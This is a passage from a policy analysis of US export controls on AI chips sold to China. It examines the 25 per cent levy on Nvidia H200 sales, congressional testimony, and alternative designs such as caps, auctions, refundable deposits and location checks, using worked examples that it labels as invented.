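Tobacco also shows how a government can acquire an interest in the seller's survival. Under a 1998 settlement, the largest American cigarette companies pay most states a yearly sum that depends partly on cigarette sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge required Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, and the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states. Many state attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, then asked the court to reduce the bond.

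The United States is far from depending on chip revenue in this way. The charge could have raised at most $820 million from Nvidia by late October 2026, less than 0.02 per cent of the more than $5 trillion that the federal government collects each year. Even $25 billion, a quarter of Jensen Huang's figure for the whole Chinese market, would be about half a per cent. The motive may still be strong for a president who wants to announce a good deal, because the political credit for a deal does not depend on its share of the budget.

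### How Trump and Huang arrived at 25 per cent

Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that Trump first proposed 50 per cent, Huang offered 15 and Trump decided on 25. According to Cameron, Huang also called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us".

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a different account the next day. Gooding quotes him recalling that Trump "was casting around and asking" what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 per cent. By Teter's account, Huang's role was to explain the commercial consequences, and he said that 25 per cent would make the sales unviable. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports Teter's statement that the administration wanted the charge to bring more money into the Treasury.

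Teter's and Huang's accounts differ on three points. Teter's list of rates does not include 50 per cent. Huang described making a counter-offer, while Teter described Huang giving advice. And Huang spoke of accepting a rate that, according to Teter, Huang had told Trump would not work.

Both accounts could be true. Teter testified that he spoke with Trump only once as general counsel, at a White House meeting on 3 December 2025, so Trump may have named 50 per cent in a conversation Teter did not hear. Negotiators also often call a price impossible before agreeing to it.

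Published reports of the two interviews mention no estimate of harm behind any of the rates. They agree that Trump got his information about the effect on sales from the person who would have to pay. In the invented market, a 50 per cent levy raises either nearly twice as much as a 25 per cent levy or nothing, depending on whether chips are scarce. Nvidia knew much more than Trump about which case was closer to reality, and had a reason to exaggerate the danger to sales. When chips are plentiful in the invented market, cutting the rate from 50 to 25 per cent increases the seller's profit by $3.65 billion a year.

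### Nvidia's part in writing the licence terms

Nvidia also influenced the security conditions, because Teter passed drafts and proposed edits between BIS and Chinese customers. Evans reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, wanted a single set of licence terms, and that Teter joined a call with American agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

The Chinese companies also asked that two more server makers, Maginfra and New Matrix, be allowed to handle the H200s, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Republican chairs, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, criticised Nvidia for helping companies such as Alibaba negotiate the conditions.

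Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold, but said detailed checks on smaller users might lead cloud companies to reject the terms. If the threshold applied to chip orders, then at $27,000 per chip, an order of up to 37,000 chips would have avoided that screening, far more than the 4,000 that BIS approved for the carmaker BYD.

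Regulators have good reasons to consult the companies they regulate. A condition that no buyer can meet works as a ban, and officials should know if they are imposing one by accident. But Nvidia was a poor judge of which conditions were worth the lost sales. Teter testified to having seen little evidence that China's military used Nvidia chips at scale, yet knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had gone.

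Nvidia would have wanted lenient export conditions with or without a levy, but the levy gives the government a similar interest. If stricter screening put off buyers of 100,000 chips, the government would collect $675 million less from a 25 per cent charge on the full price.

### A government stake in Nvidia

The government could gain a wider interest in Nvidia's sales by owning part of the company. According to Cameron, Trump told the New York Post in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake. White House officials reportedly considered the idea serious, although Trump had not yet raised it with Nvidia.

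The government already held stakes in 41 private businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and critics saw possible conflicts of interest. Primack (2026) wrote in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that such deals were not free-market capitalism, "but that ship has long since sailed".

A government stake in the seller is a worse way to limit exports than a levy. Like a tax on profit, it would not reduce sales to China, but it would increase the government's gain from each sale. In the example with plentiful chips and a 25 per cent levy, a 10 per cent stake would add $1,950 to the $8,500 per chip that the government already collects.

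If the government owned shares in Nvidia, it would also profit from the company's sales in countries where it charges no levy. When BIS tightened licensing for Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026, the government gave up no levy revenue, because it charges no levy there. As a shareholder, it would have borne part of the cost of any lost sales.

### What critics of both parties object to

Moolenaar said in 2025 that the government should not set a precedent that encourages it to license technology for Chinese AI, as Axios (2025) reported. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's China committee, said that export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either".

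Fifteen House Democrats argued in a letter released by Rep. Linda Sánchez's office (2025) that no percentage of the sale can justify exporting a chip that poses an unacceptable risk. They are right about any sale that goes ahead, because the payment doesn't make the chip less dangerous. A levy can reduce harm only by preventing sales, and at 25 per cent it may prevent few. But they treat risk as either acceptable or unacceptable. If the harm depends on how many chips China gets, a government might reasonably accept some sales while wanting to reduce their number.

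ITIF favours selling chips to China but opposes the charge. It could not tell whether American policy was meant to raise revenue, win trade concessions or protect the country's lead in chips. It also argued that a government that needs money should use ordinary taxes. This objection is harder to answer than the Democrats', because it applies even if the exports are harmless.

### Lobbying and bargains under a ban

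Officials can also misuse a ban. In July 2025, before anyone had announced a revenue share, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had held back the H20 and then agreed to resume sales as part of a deal with China over magnets. The government was already trading chip licences for rare earth magnets, which are harder to value than a percentage of revenue.

Restrictions attract lobbying too. Teter helped direct a campaign of nearly $10.5 million by the Semiconductor Industry Association to preserve technology sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. That is less than half a per cent of the $2.4 billion in licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in a single quarter, so lobbying can be a good investment even with a small chance of success.

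Officials who grant licences case by case can also do favours that the public never sees. Senate Democrats alleged in a letter published by Sen. Ron Wyden's office that the Commerce Department was rewarding the chief executives who were best at wooing Trump. The accusation came from political opponents, but officials have an opportunity for favouritism whenever licences are valuable and free.

A levy can reduce that opportunity. In the first section's market, a cap of 300,000 chips makes each permit worth $15,000, so a company with free permits for 10,000 chips gains $150 million. A levy of $15,000 per chip leaves competing sellers with no extra profit to lobby for. A levy helps less when one company dominates, because that company's licences remain very profitable after it pays the levy.

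Defenders of a levy can also point out that voters and legislators can see a published rate. The American charge was only partly transparent, since the 15 per cent share had no published rule and the 25 per cent tariff has no published receipts.

### Whether allies and rivals still believe in the controls

Export controls depend on cooperation from other governments, and a levy can make those governments doubt the stated reason for the controls. Dutch officials, for example, may be less willing to restrict more of ASML's sales if the US government is earning money from American companies' chip sales.

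Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a stable American position to plan around. It blames the instability more on repeated policy reversals than on the levy itself. The Trump administration relaxed its controls while Congress tried to tighten them. A levy that Congress set and left alone might be more credible than a ban that each administration rewrites.

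The negotiations also showed Nvidia and Beijing that the administration was willing to allow sales of a restricted chip for a fee. Huang has already said that Nvidia would pay 25 per cent on Blackwell chips. If buyers expect the next model to become available the same way, they have less reason to believe that any restriction is permanent.

### Separating the money from the decision

Congress could set the levy's rate itself or write a formula for it, which would end private bargaining between a president and a chief executive. The formula could use a published estimate of the harm per chip, and the law could require officials to explain any change. Companies would then argue about the estimate instead of the rate, but they would have to do so in public. But a fixed rate could become outdated, as India's rice duty did when world prices rose.

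Some proposals would leave officials with less to sell by applying a similar rule to the chips themselves. Moolenaar suggested in 2025 that the Commerce Department allow exports only of chips that are a "slight technical improvement" on China's own, according to The Hill. ITIF wants Congress and the administration to agree on a fixed waiting period for new chips and a ban on sales to listed organisations.

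The United States already keeps the revenue away from the licensing office, BIS, because customs officials collect the tariff and BIS does not keep it. This protects against an official who wants a larger budget, but not against a president who wants money for the Treasury. Trump took part in setting the rate.

A government could go further and keep none of the money. Since 1992 Sweden has charged large combustion plants for their nitrogen oxide emissions and returned the revenue to the same plants in proportion to the energy they produce. The revenue from a chip levy could go back to American chipmakers in proportion to their domestic sales. But this works badly when one company dominates. If Nvidia received 90 per cent of the refunds, it would get back 90 cents of every dollar it paid, and a 25 per cent levy would discourage exports about as much as one of 2.5 per cent.

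If levy revenue were earmarked for enforcement, more exports would pay for more inspections, but the enforcement budget would also depend on continued sales. In 2007, Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson studied similar incentives in American laws that let police keep property seized in drug cases. Police made more drug arrests when they could keep more of the proceeds, and local governments responded to the seizures by cutting police budgets. Earmarked chip revenue might therefore change what the Bureau of Industry and Security does without giving it much more to spend. A fixed enforcement budget, paid whether or not any chips are exported, would avoid both problems.

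**A separate security decision** most directly addresses the worry about riskier sales. Officials with no role in setting or collecting the levy would first decide which buyers and chips were acceptable, and the levy would apply only to approved sales. In the earlier example of two buyers, officials seeking revenue would prefer the weapons laboratory because it would pay more than the hospital company, while security officials would refuse the laboratory whatever it offered.

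The Defense, State and Energy departments already review many licence applications, but they answer to the same president as BIS. Trump announced both the H200 sales and the government's share five weeks before BIS changed its licensing rule. Only Congress could make a refusal on security grounds binding on the White House. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Mast and Moolenaar called for export control legislation before the end of 2026.

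Congress can also demand information under existing law. Rep. Gregory Meeks's office (2025) announced in December that Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren had used ECRA to request records on the planned H200 sales. The public did not learn how many chips BIS had approved until Mast released the figures 11 months later. A law that required BIS to publish approvals, shipments and levy receipts every quarter would let outsiders check whether approvals rose when the government needed money.

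## Designs that combine levies, caps and licences

A government can use licences to control who may buy chips and charge a levy on the approved sales. Adding a cap limits exports even when demand surges. In theory, a cap with a minimum price works better than either a cap or a levy alone, because the price limits sales when demand is weak and the cap limits them when demand is strong. The American rule of January 2026 has both, but sales never came near its cap that year. By early December 2026, Congress was close to banning Blackwell sales for 18 months and requiring location checks on exported chips.

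### A cap with a minimum price

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposes a hybrid for pollution. The government issues a fixed number of tradable permits. A firm that pollutes more than its permits allow pays a penalty on each extra unit, and a firm with unused permits receives a subsidy for each one. The penalty therefore sets a ceiling on the permit price, and the subsidy sets a floor. A plain cap is a hybrid with no floor or ceiling, and a levy is a hybrid whose floor and ceiling are equal, so the best hybrid does at least as well as the best cap or the best levy.

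For chip exports, the simplest floor is a levy on every chip sold under the cap. In the earlier worked example where harm rises steeply, ideal exports were 250,000 chips in a year of weak demand and 417,000 in a year of strong demand. A cap of 417,000 with a levy of $30,000 per chip produces exactly these amounts if sellers compete. The combination eliminates the loss that remains under the best cap or levy alone, but only because the example has just two levels of demand.

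A price ceiling on permits would let exporters exceed the cap by paying a higher charge. This is useful for pollution, because cleaning up may turn out to be ruinously expensive, but for chips it would allow extra exports just as demand surged. Suppose the ceiling is $43,300, the price of a permit in a strong year, and buyers one year value each chip at $20,000 more than in the strong year. Exports would then jump to 917,000 chips, when the ideal is 583,000. A firm cap would hold them at 417,000, which is too few, but that error would cost $1.7 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for the ceiling's.

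The comparison reverses if harm rises slowly, as the limited evidence on H200s suggests. In that version of the example, the same surge costs $4 billion under a firm cap and $0.25 billion with a ceiling. The remaining reasons to drop the ceiling are that demand and danger may surge together, as discussed earlier, and that a cap that proves too tight is easier to correct than a ceiling that lets too many chips out.

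### Auctioning a fixed number of permits

A cap with free licences leaves the scarcity value with chipmakers. An auction can move it to the government and show officials what buyers would pay. Suppose that the government offers 300,000 permits for one chip each, that competing sellers supply chips at $20,000, and that four Chinese companies send in sealed bids. (All these figures are invented.)

| Bidder | Permits requested | Bid per permit | Permits won |
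|---|---|---|---|
| Internet company | 120,000 | $24,000 | 120,000 |
| Cloud company | 110,000 | $19,000 | 110,000 |
| AI developer | 70,000 | $16,000 | 70,000 |
| Carmaker | 40,000 | $12,000 | none |

Officials accept the highest bids until the permits run out, then charge every winner the highest losing bid, $12,000. The government collects $3.6 billion, and the permits are worth $2.5 billion more to the winners than they pay. Officials can also learn from the bids what would have happened under other policies, whereas the H200 tariff gave them no comparable information. Permits under a cap of 230,000 would have sold for $16,000 each, and a levy of $14,000 would have led to the same exports as the cap of 300,000.

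A large buyer can lower the permit price by requesting fewer permits than it wants. If the internet company requests only 80,000 permits, total requests fall to 300,000, no bid loses, and the price drops to zero. The company gets a third fewer chips, but its gain rises from $1.44 billion to $1.92 billion because it pays nothing for the permits. Beijing could coordinate this among all four companies, since it already decides which of them may import H200s. Exports would still not exceed 300,000, but the auction would raise no money and the bids would no longer reveal demand.

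Krishna found that when buyers hold the permits, a dominant seller can capture the permits' value by raising its price. If chipmakers bid for the permits instead, Nvidia's only competitor is AMD.

A minimum bid helps with both problems. With a minimum of $10,000, the internet company would do better to ask for all the chips it wants. In the first section's single-seller market with a cap of 150,000, Nvidia would still buy every permit at a minimum of $15,000, and the government would collect $2.25 billion without changing exports. The minimum bid is the hybrid's price floor. Officials would still have to screen bidders before the auction.

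### The January 2026 rule as a hybrid

American policy on H200s combines a performance limit, a cap, a 25 per cent tariff and case-by-case licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) counts American shipments of a model from its launch to the date of the licence application, so the cap is a lifetime allowance rather than an annual one. Once exporters reach it, they can send China one more chip for every two that American customers buy.

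Whether the cap or the levy limits exports depends on demand. The next table uses the invented market from the section on who pays a levy, where a single seller faces buyers who will pay at most $60,000. It varies the number of chips that buyers would take if chips were free, and sets the cap at 850,000, CNAS's estimate for the H200.

| Chips buyers would take if free | Plentiful chips: cap only | Plentiful chips: cap and 25% levy | Scarce chips: cap only | Scarce chips: cap and 25% levy |
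|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 450,000 | 433,000 | 250,000 | 167,000 |
| 3 million | 850,000 | 850,000 | 750,000 | 500,000 |
| 4 million | 850,000 | 850,000 | 850,000 | 667,000 |
| 6 million | 850,000 | 850,000 | 850,000 | 850,000 |

The levy has the greatest effect when chips are scarce and demand is moderate. When chips are plentiful, it has little effect at low demand and no effect on exports at high demand.

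Once the cap binds, the levy mainly changes who gets the money. If chips are plentiful and demand is three million, buyers pay $43,000 per chip with or without the levy, and the government receives $9.1 billion that Nvidia would otherwise have kept. The government also gains $6,500 for each chip added to the cap, which gives officials a reason to raise it. The levy is still useful because it holds exports down if officials have set the cap too high.

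In 2026 Beijing's import permits probably limited sales before either instrument could. Nvidia's explanation, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), was that the H200 licences had generated little interest, but the company's sales rose sharply in the next quarter.

The cap also covers chips that the tariff does not. CNAS estimated that China could import the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every model that meets the performance limits, including the H100. The tariff applies only to the H200 and MI325X, so it would not apply to about 1.4 million of that total.

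Licences, rather than prices, determine who may lawfully hold the chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes it will deny transfers within China. A buyer with a licensed H200 therefore cannot simply sell it to the highest bidder, although this restriction may be hard to enforce inside China.

### Pegging exports to China's own production

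The January rule ties exports to American sales, which don't measure how much computing power China already has. In their April 2026 AI Frontiers essay, Phillips-Robins and Tan propose tying exports to Chinese production instead. Chipmakers could export only chips that match the performance of the best ones China makes in commercial quantities. A cap would then hold the American lead in total computing power at about 8 or 9 to 1.

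The quality rule is stricter than current policy. The H200 would not qualify, because it has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which the essay treats as China's best chip. The administration was reportedly planning to sell chips about 18 months behind the best American ones. Under that approach, exported chips would improve as fast as Nvidia's designs, even if Huawei's did not improve.

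The cap follows from simple arithmetic. If the United States has computing power U, China has C, and the target ratio is R, the exports that bring the ratio to the target are

x = U/R − C,

provided that they do not reduce American supply. Suppose that the United States has the equivalent of 20 million H100s and China 2 million. A target of 9 to 1 allows exports equivalent to 222,000 H100s, and a target of 8 to 1 allows 500,000. Representative Moolenaar's cut-off of 10 to 1 allows none.

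The result is very sensitive to C. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply a total for China of between 1.6 million and 2.9 million, and within that range a target of 8 to 1 could allow 900,000 chips or none. Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that estimation is the main practical difficulty. They object to Moolenaar's idea of a yearly estimate from the intelligence agencies because the agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial analysis and one mistake would affect a whole year of orders. They suggest a conservative ratio if the greater danger is underestimating China's total.

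Beijing would also have a reason to hide chips, because each chip Huawei makes would lower the import allowance by one chip of equal performance. Understating output by 100,000 chips would let China import 100,000 more. If the estimates were accurate, higher Chinese output would replace imports until the allowance reached zero, and only then add to China's total. Under the quality rule, however, a better Huawei chip would entitle China to better American ones.

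A cap that fixes the ratio of American to Chinese computing power does not limit the potential harm, because China's permitted total grows along with America's. CNAS estimates that American computing power has historically grown about threefold a year. If that continues, an 8-to-1 ratio would let China's permitted total rise from 2.5 million to 7.5 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is acceptable to a government that cares only about its lead, but not to one that worries about what China or a small group could do with a given amount of computing power.

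### A levy that rises with exports

A levy per unit of performance could instead start low and rise as exports accumulate. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, studied charges that rise in steps as a firm pollutes more. They found that, under particular conditions, the best scheme has infinitely many steps, which makes it a straight line. But firms at different points on the line face different charges, so reducing pollution costs more in total than necessary. A single schedule based on all chip exporters' combined exports would largely avoid this problem.

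In the example with steep harm, the levy would start at $10,000 and rise by $8,000 for every 100,000 chips exported, exactly as the harm does. If sellers compete, exports are the ideal number in all three years: 250,000 in the weak year, 417,000 in the strong year and 583,000 in the surge year. A single dominant seller would take into account that each sale raises the levy on its later ones, and would export 250,000 chips in an average year instead of the ideal 333,000. In that case, officials should make the schedule less steep.

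When Chinese demand surges, the production peg holds exports constant, while the rising levy lets them grow at an increasing price. If Huawei's output fell short by the equivalent of 370,000 H200s, the gap between the two forecasts for 2026, the peg would allow 370,000 more exports, enough to replace the whole shortfall. Under the rising levy, competing sellers would export only about 123,000 more, leaving China with less computing power than under the peg.

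The levy is easier to administer than the peg because customs officials can count exports, but nobody can count China's chips. However, the levy's designers need to estimate how harm rises with quantity, whereas the peg's ratio is a political choice. Exporters would also rush to ship early in the year, while the levy was low, unless the government charged everyone the final rate. And officials would have to write off old chips as they lost importance, or obsolete chips would keep pushing up the levy.

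### First refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, would have made chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before they could get an export licence. In effect, this is an export cap that falls as American demand rises. Suppose factories can make a million chips. If Americans want 900,000, at most 100,000 can go abroad, and if they want more than a million, the rule becomes a ban. The rule has no effect when there are enough chips for both American and foreign buyers.

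The effect of requiring Nvidia to offer chips to Americans first depends largely on the price. In the earlier example with scarce chips, Nvidia charged Americans $30,000 and Chinese buyers $45,000. If Nvidia could make the offer at $45,000, few Americans would accept and exports would hardly change. If it had to make the offer at $30,000, Americans could buy all the chips they wanted before Nvidia exported any.

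Thomas Howell, the trade lawyer who doubted that H200 production displaces newer chips, attacked the bill in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. He called it protectionism because it would ration even chips that posed no security threat, and argued that the paperwork would delay deliveries to everyone. He also said the shortage it addressed did not exist, quoting a White House official who had said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips. That last argument has weakened, since TSMC soon ran short of advanced capacity. The objection about protectionism is stronger, because first refusal helps American developers stay ahead but applies regardless of how dangerous the chip or its foreign buyer is.

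Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the final defence bill in 2025. The January 2026 rule revived part of the idea with its certificate about American supply, but this is weaker than first refusal because American customers never receive an offer.

### Refundable deposits and location checks

A levy charges every buyer, whereas a refundable deposit would cost mainly those who break the rules. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, would pay a deposit on each chip and get the money back in stages as long as the chip passed regular location checks.

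To deter diversion, the deposit has to exceed the profit from smuggling divided by the chance that checks expose a missing chip. At the April 2026 premium of roughly $56,000 on a B300, the deposit would have to be $70,000 if checks expose 80 per cent of missing chips. That is about the price of the chip. An honest buyer who borrowed that sum at 8 per cent would pay $5,600 a year in interest. At November's highest asking price, the deposit would have to be about $445,000, which few buyers could afford. Deposits therefore suit chips with a modest black-market premium better than the newest ones.

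In one kind of check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. Burga notes that a smuggler can easily take a chip offline, but that the missing replies would alert officials. With a deposit, the buyer would also lose money. But the checks cannot show who is using the chip, so they would not stop a Chinese company from renting it.

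A deposit that buyers lose only if they break a licence condition looks more like a penalty than a tax, which may help it survive a challenge under the Export Clause. Congress might still have to amend the law that prohibits licence fees.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks without a deposit. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply through data centre inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia also announced on 30 November that specialist AI cloud companies outside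 the United States would have to use its tracking software, which makes the association's doubts less plausible. Industry groups also argue that tracking would lead foreign customers to distrust American chips. This objection is stronger, particularly in countries that could buy from Huawei.

### The chip bills before Congress

Three bills were due to be added to the defence bill that Congress was finishing in December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. None of the three had become law by then.

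The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes this as a reduction from two years. The act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would add location checks. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. If the MATCH Act slowed Huawei's growth, Chinese chipmakers could replace fewer of the chips that a ban, cap or levy kept out.

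Together, the bills and the existing rules would temporarily ban exports of the newest chips and allow exports of the H200 subject to a cap, a levy and a licence. A ban with a fixed end date gives Chinese companies less reason to invest in replacements than a permanent ban would, but it also gives them a reason to wait for Blackwells instead of buying taxed H200s.

The table compares the main designs, assuming equal enforcement. Legality refers to American law.

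| Design | Certainty of legal quantity | Evasion | Sorting of buyers | Revenue motive | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | high: no exports | high reward for smuggling, but violations are easiest to spot | refuses everyone | none | clear |
| Cap with free permits | high: fixed maximum | reward grows as the cap tightens | poor unless officials screen buyers | none, but sellers lobby for permits | clear |
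| Levy | low: varies with demand | reward grows with the rate | poor: favours those who pay most | strong | doubtful |
| Auctioned cap | high: fixed maximum | same as a cap of the same size | poor unless officials screen bidders | moderate: officials gain by adding permits | probably unlawful without new legislation, and perhaps even with it |
| Cap with levy and licence | high: fixed maximum, with fewer exports when demand is weak | same as a cap, or slightly greater when the levy binds | best available, but unreliable | moderate: officials gain by raising the cap | clear for the cap and licence, doubtful for the levy |
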